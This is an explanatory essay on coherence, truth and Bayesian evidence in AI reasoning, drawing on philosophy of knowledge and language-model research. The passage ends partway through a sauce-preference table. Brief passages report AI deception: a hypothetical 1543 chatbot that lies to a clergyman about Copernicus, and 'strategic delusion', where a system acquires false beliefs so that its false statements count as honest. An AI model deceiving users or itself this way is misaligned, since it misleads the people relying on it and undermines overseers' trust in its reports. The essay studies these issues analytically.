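# Can an AI system's reasoning be trusted when it favours coherence over truth?

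## What coherence, truth and evidence mean for an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of human writing. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for facts, give them long programming jobs and, increasingly, let them reason through questions that have no answer key. Whether that reasoning can be trusted depends heavily on how a model handles evidence against its conclusions. Any reasoner, human or artificial, that cares most about its beliefs fitting together can keep them that way by explaining away whatever conflicts with them.

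Researchers disagree about how much language models favour coherence at the expense of truth. Some argue that a preference for coherence leads a system away from truth. Others consider coherence one of the better ways to find the truth when there are no known answers to check against. A third group thinks current models contradict themselves so often that too much coherence is not the main worry.

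In this debate, a model's "belief" means what the model states or acts on, with no claim about an inner life. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, similarly uses behaviour to define AI systems that pursue knowledge. It leaves open whether a machine can form justified beliefs in the way a person can.

### Consistency, coherence and truth

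Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, retells a detective story that the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made up. A detective has a strong case against a Mr Dunnit. Dunnit had a motive for the murder, and several credible witnesses report seeing him commit it. But another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time.

If the detective left that last witness out of the case file, the file would be much more coherent, because every item in it would support the others, but Dunnit would be no more likely to be guilty.

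The full file was already consistent. A set of statements is consistent if it contains no contradiction, and "a witness says she saw him elsewhere" does not contradict "he did it", because witnesses make mistakes. Consistency matters because incompatible statements cannot all be true, as Haack (2004) points out in *Coherence, Consistency, Cogency, Congruity, Cohesiveness, &c*. But consistency is easy to achieve, and many false stories are consistent.

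Coherence also requires the statements to support or predict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a definition from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 that a set of reported facts is coherent if each becomes more probable when all the rest are assumed true. Dunnit's motive and the eyewitness reports together meet this definition, but they no longer do once the alibi is added. Philosophers have since proposed many numerical measures of coherence and have not agreed on one.

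Whether an account of a murder is true depends on what happened that night. Some philosophers have held instead that a statement is true because it coheres with a certain set of other statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* sets out a classic objection that goes back to Bertrand Russell, using its own example: "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of statements. Defenders reply that nobody believes that set. The argument about AI concerns whether coherence is what philosophers call truth-conducive, meaning that more coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true, other things equal. That argument does not depend on which side is right about what truth is.

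In Klein and Warfield's own version, the detective does not drop the witness. She checks further and finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin whom the witness mistook for him. This file is coherent too, and here evidence supports its coherence. That evidence must include where the twin was that night, because the mere existence of a twin would cast as much doubt on the people who saw "Dunnit" at the scene as on the witness who saw him far away. A detective who used the twin's existence to dismiss only the alibi would again be making the file coherent without enough evidence.

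### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes's rule states how much a piece of evidence ought to change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data better than its negation does. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 is disconfirming.

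This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Suppose the motive and the eyewitnesses have brought the odds of Dunnit's guilt to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A credible witness then places him two hundred miles away. Suppose the chance of such testimony is 5 per cent if he is guilty and 50 per cent if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 5/50, or one tenth, so the odds fall to 9 to 10, a probability of about 47 per cent. The detective then finds a hotel bill showing that the twin spent the night in the distant town. If that find is eight times as probable given guilt as given innocence, the odds rise to 72 to 10, or about 88 per cent. If the detective had ignored the witness, the probability would have stayed at 90 per cent without the hotel bill.

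The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a chapter for forensic scientists, explains that the rule takes the subjectivity out of the updating but leaves it in the prior, the odds a reasoner starts with. A detective who began at 999 to 1 would still be about 99 per cent sure of Dunnit's guilt after hearing the alibi, and could rightly conclude that the witness had probably made a mistake. So keeping a belief despite contrary evidence does not prove bad reasoning, but the odds do have to fall. If she is so sure of Dunnit's guilt that she treats the alibi as equally probable either way, she has set the likelihood ratio to 1 and her odds don't change. She has then counted her prior twice, once as the starting point and once as a reason to ignore the evidence.

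### Coherence as constraint, as evidence and as goal

Coherence can play three roles in reasoning. The most modest, which nobody in the debate objects to, is to act as a constraint. A reasoner should not contradict itself, and if it finds that it has, it must give up at least one of the conflicting claims.

Coherence can also be evidence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann say it raises confidence in a body of information when the information comes from independent and partly reliable sources. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why both conditions are needed. If two witnesses have not spoken to each other, and each one's report is four times as probable if Dunnit is guilty as if he is innocent, their agreement multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 × 4 = 16. If the second witness only repeats the first, the multiplier stays at 4. If both are guessing, each ratio is 1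 and the odds don't change. People can dispute whether two particular sources are independent, but the principle is widely accepted.

The dispute begins when coherence becomes a goal, which happens when a person or a procedure selects beliefs because they fit together, regardless of what made them fit. In Haack's example, a teacher who has made a mistake in adding up the marks on an exam would be "worse than foolish" to go on adding them up wrongly to stay consistent with the first error. Those who defend coherence as a goal have a better reason for seeking it than the teacher does. They think truths fit together more easily than errors do, so a search for fit will tend to end at the truth.

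### Keeping score against the world

Calibration, one of two measures of accuracy that come up often in research on model reasoning, compares stated confidence with results. Of all the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80 per cent, about 80 per cent turn out true. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

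The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish days when the event happens from days when it does not. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, reports that eight language models scored between 0.20 and 0.27 on its forecasting questions, while a crowd of people scored 0.15. Some of the models therefore did worse than if they had answered 0.5 every time.

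The score is also useful as a training target because forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability p and announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

Forecasts don't score better for agreeing with each other. Someone convinced that a recession is coming may give an 80 per cent chance both to rising unemployment and to falling house prices. These forecasts support each other, but if the recession doesn't arrive and neither event happens, each scores 0.64, the square of its 0.8 error.

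### Where coherence can become a model's goal

Developers build a language model in stages, and coherence can inadvertently become a goal at more than one of them. In pretraining, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Repeating this many times over a huge collection of documents produces a pretrained model. This process rewards the model for predicting what people write, and truth helps only to the extent that it makes writing more predictable.

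In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how language models handle false statements in their training data. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, so the wrong solutions were consistent with one another. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution relative to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 per cent.

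Against random errors, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59 per cent share, while smaller ones showed no preference for it. Against the systematic errors, no model preferred the truth. The correct share ran from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, falling below 50 because the false solutions were slightly shorter. These models failed to tell the coherent falsehood from the truth, rather than favouring it. In larger models, of up to about three billion parameters, Krestnikov made the choice of error predictable from the problem, and the correct share dropped from 55 to 43 per cent, even though the correct solution was still more common in the training text than the particular wrong one. The truth was preferred to one false rule of a different construction, for reasons that Krestnikov could not establish. All these models are also tiny by current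 standards, so the finding is only suggestive about pretraining.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward may come from human raters, another model, or a check against a known solution. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complains in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that developers optimise for goals such as user satisfaction and task completion, and so end up with "plausibility engines". When there is no known solution, developers can train a model directly for agreement with itself, by rewarding the answer that appears most often among its attempts.

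A model can also favour coherence over truth in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so a guess in the second line can serve as a premise in the tenth. Most human writing builds on what came before, and a model that has learned to continue such writing has some tendency to do the same. Experiments are needed to determine how strong this tendency is, and whether reinforcement learning weakens it by rewarding models that catch their own mistakes. A chain of thought is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, warn that it can be a plausible-sounding explanation for an output that was already fixed.

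### An honest model can still be at fault

Honesty is different from both truthfulness and truth-seeking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which requires that a statement be true, from honesty, which requires only that the speaker believe it. A system with limited knowledge can always be honest, even though it cannot always be truthful. Truth-seeking is a readiness to revise what one believes.

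*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the difference with an imaginary chatbot of 1543, trained on church texts, whose user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest chatbot reasons that he probably is, notices that the user is a clergyman, and tells him that the theory is false. An honest chatbot may give the same reply because it has concluded, sincerely so to speak, that the theory is wrong since it contradicts the Pope. Its answer matches its reasoning, so a check for lying would find no problem. A truth-seeking chatbot asks whether astronomical observations might be a better authority than the Pope, and what the new theory predicts.

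Pressure to be honest could even give a system a reason to deceive itself. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a warning that Evans and colleagues gave in 2021: if a system may say only what it believes, and would gain by saying something false, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief. This is called strategic delusion. *Honesty and Its Limits* attributes the problem to too narrow a definition of honesty, and Anthropic appears to want a broader one. Its guidelines for the character of its model Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), count "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of honesty, and that requires more than sincerely reporting one's beliefs.

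Marchal and colleagues judge that current AI agents are not explicitly truth-seeking. They say the agents do not question their representations or look for evidence against them unprompted, and pursue accuracy mainly as a means to reward. They base this partly on a 2023 study of self-correction, which is old for the field. They also want a truth-seeking agent to maximise "accuracy and coherence", as though the two never conflicted.

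Honesty is also hard to use as a test in practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes look inside a model to determine what it assesses to be true, but that honesty has no working definition when they cannot. Truth-seeking is easier to examine from outside, at least in principle. A researcher can give a model evidence with a known likelihood ratio and check whether its stated probabilities and its actions change by the right amount.

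## The case that favouring coherence leads away from truth

A reasoner that makes coherence its goal may become worse at noticing its own mistakes. The strongest version of the argument for this has six steps.

1. Coherence is a relation between a reasoner's beliefs. Truth is a relation between those beliefs and the world.
2. Many systems of belief are equally coherent but contradict one another, so coherence alone cannot single out the true one.
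3. When an observation conflicts with a system, the reasoner can restore the fit either by revising the system or by dismissing the observation. Logic allows both.
4. Dismissing the observation is usually cheaper. Few other beliefs depend on a single observation, whereas a central belief cannot change without changing many others.
5. A reasoner that maximises coherence will take the cheaper course, and so will tend to dismiss awkward observations even when they are accurate.
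6. Awkward observations are how the world corrects a false belief. A reasoner that tends to dismiss them will tend to keep its errors.

### Coherent systems that contradict each other

In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell argued that the belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of what happened in 1649. The belief that he died in his bed would be false however carefully someone formed it. Russell then imagined a novelist who invents a past for the world that fits everything we know but differs from what happened. He thought similar but less fanciful cases arise in science, where two or more hypotheses often account for all the known facts and researchers may not find a fact that decides between them. Philosophers call this the alternative-systems objection. If coherence were enough to justify a belief, it would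 justify each of several systems of belief that cannot all be true.

The closely related isolation objection is that a system's coherence depends only on what is inside it, so it is hard to see how coherence alone could guide us to anything outside. Russell came close to this objection in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he wrote that beliefs must be tested against observation as well as harmonise with other beliefs. He added that a consistent fairy tale, however elaborate, is "a different thing from truth".

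Russell aimed these remarks at coherence as a definition of truth. He still thought it an important test of truth for someone who already knows some truths. Most philosophers who defend coherence also give a special role to beliefs close to experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In the resulting mixed theory, coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some support. The isolation objection is therefore most serious for a reasoner with no outside input. A language model that checks its answers only against its other answers has no outside input during the check, although the text it learned from records many people's observations.

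### Which belief gives way

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that observations never force a reasoner to give up one particular belief. He compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. A conflict with experience at the edge requires some adjustment inside, but the reasoner has a lot of choice about where to make it. Any statement can be "held true come what may" if the believer changes enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none there can keep the belief by pleading hallucination.

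Quine also observed that people tend to disturb their whole system of beliefs as little as possible. In a case like the Elm Street one, he expected this tendency to lead people to give up the belief about brick houses, since hardly anything else depends on it. The tendency is more likely to work against the evidence when an observation conflicts with a belief that supports many others. Quine did not recommend explaining observations away, and insisted that the edge of the system must stay in line with experience.

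The philosopher Paul Thagard's scheme makes the drawbacks of favouring coherence easier to count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, two claims that fit together create a constraint, which a reasoner satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. If the claims conflict, satisfying the constraint means accepting one and rejecting the other. The reasoner sorts all the claims into accepted and rejected to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

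Suppose five claims all support one another, giving ten constraints, one for each pair. A new observation conflicts with one of the claims, adding an eleventh. Accepting the five claims and rejecting the observation satisfies all eleven constraints. Giving up only the contradicted claim, which may well be the sensible response, breaks four. Accepting the observation and rejecting all five claims also satisfies all eleven, so counting satisfied constraints gives no reason to prefer either of these opposite views. But a reasoner that already accepts the five claims can reject the observation without giving up any of them.

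Thagard's full theory makes observations harder to reject, because one of its principles gives them some acceptability of their own. A defender of coherence can add that reasoners also have beliefs about how reliable their sources are. If the detective trusts credible witnesses who say they saw Dunnit commit the murder, ignoring the credible witness who saw him elsewhere conflicts with that trust. A reasoner can dismiss an observation with little loss of coherence only if it has no settled view of how reliable its sources are, or applies that view unevenly. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can dismiss observations this easily.

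### One missing report

A small calculation shows how much harm a single dismissal can do. A reasoner starts with even odds on a claim. Four independent reports each favour the claim by 4 to 1. A fifth report, from a very reliable source, counts against it by 500 to 1. Using all five gives

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/500 = 256/500

or a probability of about 34 per cent. The claim is probably false. If the reasoner drops the fifth report because it does not fit, the odds become 256 to 1, and the probability rises to about 99.6 per cent.

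The four remaining reports are good evidence, and the arithmetic on them is correct. They also agree with one another, so a check for contradictions would find none. Only someone who knows about the fifth report can see the mistake. Leaving that report out violates what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, which requires a reasoner to use all the relevant evidence when working out a probability.

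### Adding beliefs to make the others fit

A reasoner can also raise coherence by adding beliefs. Klein and Warfield, who invented the story of Mr Dunnit, argued in 1994 that raising coherence this way can make a set of beliefs less likely to be true. The identical twin makes the detective's file more coherent because he explains the alibi. But the twin is one more thing she could be wrong about, so the file is less likely to contain only true beliefs. In general, the probability that A, B and C are all true cannot be higher than the probability that A and B are both true.

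Merricks accepts the mathematics but thinks the probability that all of a person's beliefs are true is the wrong test. By that standard, nobody could become better justified by learning more, and the safest policy would be to believe almost nothing. He proposes considering the probability of each belief separately. Dunnit's guilt is more probable if his twin was two hundred miles away that night than if the alibi has no explanation, and adding the belief about the twin makes none of the other beliefs in the file less probable.

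In another reply, from 2002, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson argued that Klein and Warfield left out the evidence for the added belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jane reports that an animal called Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin.

An example with invented numbers shows how Rick's report can change the result. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Tweety is a penguin, a 1 per cent chance of some other flightless bird, a 49 per cent chance of a bird that flies, and a 49 per cent chance of a flightless animal that is not a bird. Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2 per cent and the chance of a penguin is 1 per cent, as Klein and Warfield's argument requires. Suppose also that the reports are independent and that each is four times as likely to be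 made if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 7.5 per cent. After Rick has spoken too, the chance that all three are right is about 13.6 per cent, so the larger, more coherent set is now more probable than the smaller set was before he spoke.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, adds that he knows of no use of coherence in the theory of knowledge that concerns statements with no reports behind them. These replies answer Klein and Warfield, but they don't help a reasoner that invents a twin without evidence or ignores the alibi.

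### The impossibility theorems

Two theorems show that no measure of coherence is guaranteed to be a dependable sign of truth, even when the sources are independent and each has some credibility.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out a version of the theorem they published in 2003. They assume several independent sources, all equally reliable, each reporting a different statement. They then show that four plausible principles cannot all hold:

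- Sets of several statements can be more or less coherent.
- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- A set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements in it and of their combinations.
- The more coherent a set is, the more confidence it deserves, other things equal.

Their proof uses a formula for how confident a reasoner should be that three reported statements are all true:

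confidence = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that none of the statements is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. The ratio x is the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that the source reports it if it is true. Reliability is 1 − x, so a perfect source scores 1 and a worthless one scores 0. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of statements that are equally probable before any reports.

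| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None false (a₀) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One false (a₁) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two false (a₂) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three false (a₃) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Confidence if reliability is 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| Confidence if reliability is 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

When sources are highly reliable, several false reports at once are very unlikely, so the main danger is a single error, which is less probable in Set B than in Set A. When sources are less reliable, two errors become a serious possibility, and most of Set B's probability falls on that case. A measure that ranks A as more coherent is therefore misleading for highly reliable sources, while one that ranks B as more coherent is misleading for less reliable ones.

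Olsson's theorem covers a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses tell exactly the same story. Each witness is either fully reliable or a pure guesser, and nobody knows which. Let h be the probability of the story before anyone tells it, and r the probability that a witness is reliable. A guesser tells the story with probability h, whether or not it is true. After both witnesses have told it, its probability is

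(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

An unlikely story starts with a lower probability, but two witnesses who are guessing are also less likely to agree on it, so agreement on it is stronger evidence. The value of r, the chance that each witness is reliable, determines which effect is larger. Suppose one story has a prior probability of 10 per cent and another has 30 per cent. If r is 50 per cent, agreement between two witnesses raises the first to 93 per cent and the second to 89 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, agreement raises the first to 33 per cent and the second to 45 per cent. Any measure that scores one of these agreements as more coherent than the other will favour the less probable story for some value of r. A measure can avoid this only by giving every case of full agreement the same score, and then it cannot help anyone choose between them.

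Philosophers have disputed several of the assumptions. Michael Huemer questions the standard definition of independence, and other critics would hold more things equal when comparing two sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, holding too much equal would make coherence truth-conducive by definition. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the principle that, of any two sets, one must be at least as coherent as the other. They suggest that for some complicated sets, it makes little sense to ask which is more coherent.

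Others accept the theorems and look for a looser connection with truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. Hartmann and Trpin argue in *Why Coherence Matters* that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is missing.

I think these replies succeed in limiting what the theorems can do for the case against coherence.

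The theorems rule out a guarantee that favouring coherence leads to truth, though it can still be a useful rule of thumb. But they assume independent sources, and a language model's answers all come from the same parameters, so coherence may be a less reliable guide to truth for a language model than in the cases the theorems describe.

### Simulating a reasoner that filters its evidence

Neither theorem covers a reasoner that discards evidence, but Trpin and Justin simulated one in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. Their simplest world has four features: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. Rain has a probability of 80 per cent under cloud and 20 per cent otherwise, and similar figures link the other features. The agents know which features influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. They start with beliefs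 that may be close to the truth or far from it, and make 100 observations in each of 50 rounds.

Ordinary agents use every observation. Coherence agents first work out what they would believe if they accepted a new batch of observations. They then find the state of the world that those beliefs make most probable, such as cloud, rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, and calculate a score for how well those four facts fit together. If the score is lower than it is under their present beliefs, they reject the whole batch.

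Trpin and Justin corrupted the evidence in two ways. In some runs, they flipped between 5 and 30 per cent of the recorded values at random. In others, some observations came from a false version of the world, as if a sprinkler company had understated how much rain wets the grass. They measured how far each agent's final probabilities were from the true ones. In this table, a positive number means the coherence agent ended up closer to the truth than the ordinary agent.

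| Evidence | Starting beliefs close to the truth | Starting beliefs far from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% random errors | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 5% random errors | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% chance of biased evidence | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Filtering helped most when random errors were common and the agent's starting beliefs were good. Random errors weaken the apparent links between rain, cloud and wet grass, so noisy batches tend to look less coherent. An agent that rejects such batches stays near its starting beliefs, which helps if those beliefs are accurate. When errors were rare, filtering slowed learning, and agents with poor starting beliefs kept them longer.

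When the evidence included biased observations, the coherence filter sometimes kept those and rejected accurate ones. In one run, an ordinary agent moved towards the truth while one using the filter moved away from it. Trpin and Justin had made the false world less coherent than the real one, so the filter was not simply favouring a more coherent falsehood. The filter's rule may be partly responsible, because each batch of evidence an agent accepts sets a minimum score for the next. An agent that overestimates how well things fit together may therefore reject the accurate evidence that would correct it.

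The losses were mostly small. In the four-feature world, the largest loss from filtering biased evidence was 0.14, much less than the largest gain under random noise. In a world with eight features, losses reached 0.51 and gains 1.43. Trpin and Justin attribute the gains to the filter's conservatism. They did not compare the filter with an agent that rejected batches at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from coherence and how much from reluctance to change. The result suggests that filtering by coherence is more dangerous for a language model when the errors in its evidence point the same way than when they are random.

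### Fair and unfair dismissal

Some evidence should be dismissed. In 2011, researchers on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had travelled faster than light. The result was statistically strong, but it contradicted relativity, so many physicists suspected a mistake. Investigators later found a faulty fibre-optic cable connection, and the corrected measurements agreed with relativity.

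Trpin and Justin contrast this with Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air, so his answer was slightly wrong. Later experiments often gave better values, but physicists played them down or dismissed them as outliers because they disagreed with Millikan's, and the correction took decades.

Bayes's rule shows how much doubt a surprising result deserves. Suppose the fifth report in the earlier calculation comes from an instrument, and that 500 to 1 is the strength of its evidence when it is working. A working instrument gives this reading half the time if the claim is false, and once in a thousand times if the claim is true. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the instrument is broken, and a broken one gives the reading half the time either way. The probability of the reading if the claim is true is then

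0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

The probability of the reading if the claim is false is still 0.5, so the reading counts against the claim by only about 10 to 1. The odds on the claim fall from 256 to 1 to about 26 to 1, which leaves it 96 per cent probable. The reasoner should also now be about 95 per cent sure that the instrument is broken, largely because the reading conflicts with the other four reports, and this is a reasonable way to use coherence.

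The mistake is to discount evidence by more than its unreliability warrants. If the chance of a broken instrument were 1 per cent instead of 10, the same reading would lower the claim's probability to about 75 per cent. Even with the 10 per cent fault rate, a second independent instrument giving the same reading would lower the probability from 96 to 73 per cent, and a third would lower it to 21. A reasoner that discards each reading because it doesn't fit will stay at 99.6 per cent however many arrive. Any one of the later measurements of the electron's charge might have been a mistake, but physicists who dismissed them one at a time could not see how unlikely it was that all the measurements were wrong.

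## The case that coherence leads towards truth

Physicists should have taken the later measurements of the electron's charge seriously because those measurements agreed with one another. This kind of agreement is the main reason to think that coherence leads towards truth. The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that it does, but the argument requires only that coherence tends to lead towards truth, and some researchers think they have found this tendency in language models.

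### Witnesses who agree

C. I. Lewis made the argument in 1946 with the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A single report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may be improbable to begin with. The witnesses' agreement is still strong evidence, because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so false witnesses would be unlikely to agree. Lewis compared this improbability to that of drawing one marble at a time from a huge collection and getting the only white one every time.

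*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, each of whom starts with a 10 per cent chance of being guilty. Suppose each witness has a one in five chance of having recognised the criminal, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.28 if he is guilty and 0.08 if he is not, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt to 28 per cent. Two raise it to 58 per cent, three to 83 and four to 94, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

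The result depends on the witnesses making different mistakes. Suppose a newspaper has printed Smith's photograph, and everyone who failed to recognise the criminal names Smith. A witness is now certain to name Smith if he is guilty and 80 per cent likely to name him if he is innocent. Four witnesses who all name Smith raise the probability of his guilt from 10 per cent to only 21 per cent, although their reports match just as well as before.

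Lewis thought each witness also needed at least a little credibility. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would suffice even if none of them had any credibility individually. On the usual definitions, Lewis was right, since agreement between witnesses who are only guessing does not make what they say more likely to be true. Michael Huemer published the first proof of this kind in 1997, but he now rejects its definitions of independence and of a worthless report. *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* argues that coherentists can accept the result anyway, because holding that every belief gets its justification from other beliefs does not commit them to saying that witnesses have no credibility.

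If Lewis was right, a language model whose answers were no better than guesses would gain nothing from making them agree.

### Observation and the rest of what we believe

In a passage quoted by Hauptli (2013) in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, BonJour accepted that a theory of justification must give some reason to think that people who follow it will probably reach the truth. His own reason relied on observation. He required a system of beliefs to take in what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which occur to a person without inference. For example, someone glances at a desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. Something outside her system of beliefs causes this belief, but it is justified within the system because she also believes that such beliefs are usually right. BonJour argued that if a system keeps taking in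 spontaneous beliefs and stays coherent for a long time, the best explanation is that it matches the world.

*Coherentism Discomposed* objects that BonJour's requirement is ambiguous. If a system need only include the belief that some of its beliefs come from observation, a fantasy could meet the requirement. If some of its beliefs must actually come from observation, the theory is no longer purely about coherence. BonJour later moved away from coherentism. The objection matters less for AI, because nobody needs coherence to work alone. The important question is how much a model has learned about the world before it starts looking for coherence.

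Donald Davidson held that "nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him. He also argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because we can work out what people mean only by assuming that they are mostly right about the things around them. If he was right, a belief that fits with a person's other beliefs fits with mostly true ones. The case for coherence in language models is similar, but it depends on the training data. Enough of what a model has learned must be true for a claim's agreement with it to be a good sign that the claim is true.

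### Filling gaps in the web of truth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in 2024 when asked how models could overcome gaps and mistakes in their training data. He said that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies do not fit in. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines the assumption behind this optimism, that truths support one another closely enough for someone who knows many of them to infer the rest.

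He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone has lost the statement that the x is not in the right-hand column, but still knows that there is exactly one x, that it is not in the top or bottom row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. The x must then be in one of the other two squares of the middle row, so the lost statement follows from the others.

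Connections between truths can also expose errors. If several witnesses conspire to deceive a detective, their story will probably contradict something she establishes for certain, and she can then reconsider everything they told her. But the same connections can spread a mistake. Rome is in Italy, so it is true that either Rome is in Italy or iron is not a metal. Someone who keeps believing that either/or statement but comes to believe that Rome is not in Italy must conclude, falsely, that iron is not a metal. Queloz therefore suggests giving authoritative sources extra weight when rival systems are equally coherent.

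He thinks current models probably make only limited use of these connections, and points out that a model can produce a coherent answer without using them. The technology writer Kelly, in *AIs Want to Be Honest*, is more optimistic, and argues that training on a vast body of mutually supporting facts gives models a bias towards truth. But he also says that this bias comes from consensus. Textbooks, maps and novels all correctly give London as the capital of England, but they would also agree on a mistake they had all copied from the same source.

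Queloz's main doubt concerns normative questions, which are about what is valuable or what people ought to do. He draws on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, that some of them inherently conflict, and that they can't be measured on a common scale. Someone deciding whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings has reason to be honest and reason to be kind. Both reasons may be genuine even though they conflict, whereas two conflicting beliefs about geography can't both be true. Whichever value the person acts on, they may still regret going against the other. A model that dropped one of the values to make its moral views more coherent would lose something true.

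Utilitarians and Kantians think moral truths do fit together, so this doubt depends on a disputed theory. Even on that theory, it is consistent to say there is a reason to lie and also a reason not to. Filling gaps is the greater difficulty. A model that had learned about honesty but not kindness could not infer kindness the way Rescher's reader infers the position of the x.

### Measuring coherence in bits

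In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why several methods make language models more accurate without giving them any correct answers to learn from. They think the methods draw on what the model learned in pretraining about which answers tend to go together. The methods do this by searching for the set of answers that is most jointly predictable to the model, a process they call coherence optimisation.

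They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Each P is the probability the model gives to an answer when the earlier questions and answers are in its prompt. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible coherence is zero. The sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so the order of the questions should make no difference. With real language models the order makes some difference, so the equality is approximate.

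The negative of coherence is a description length. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so an answer with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. A coherent set of answers can therefore be written down briefly, as when a few principles generate all of them. A long list of exceptions needs many bits.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with sauces. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to what a person puts on burgers and on fries:

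| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
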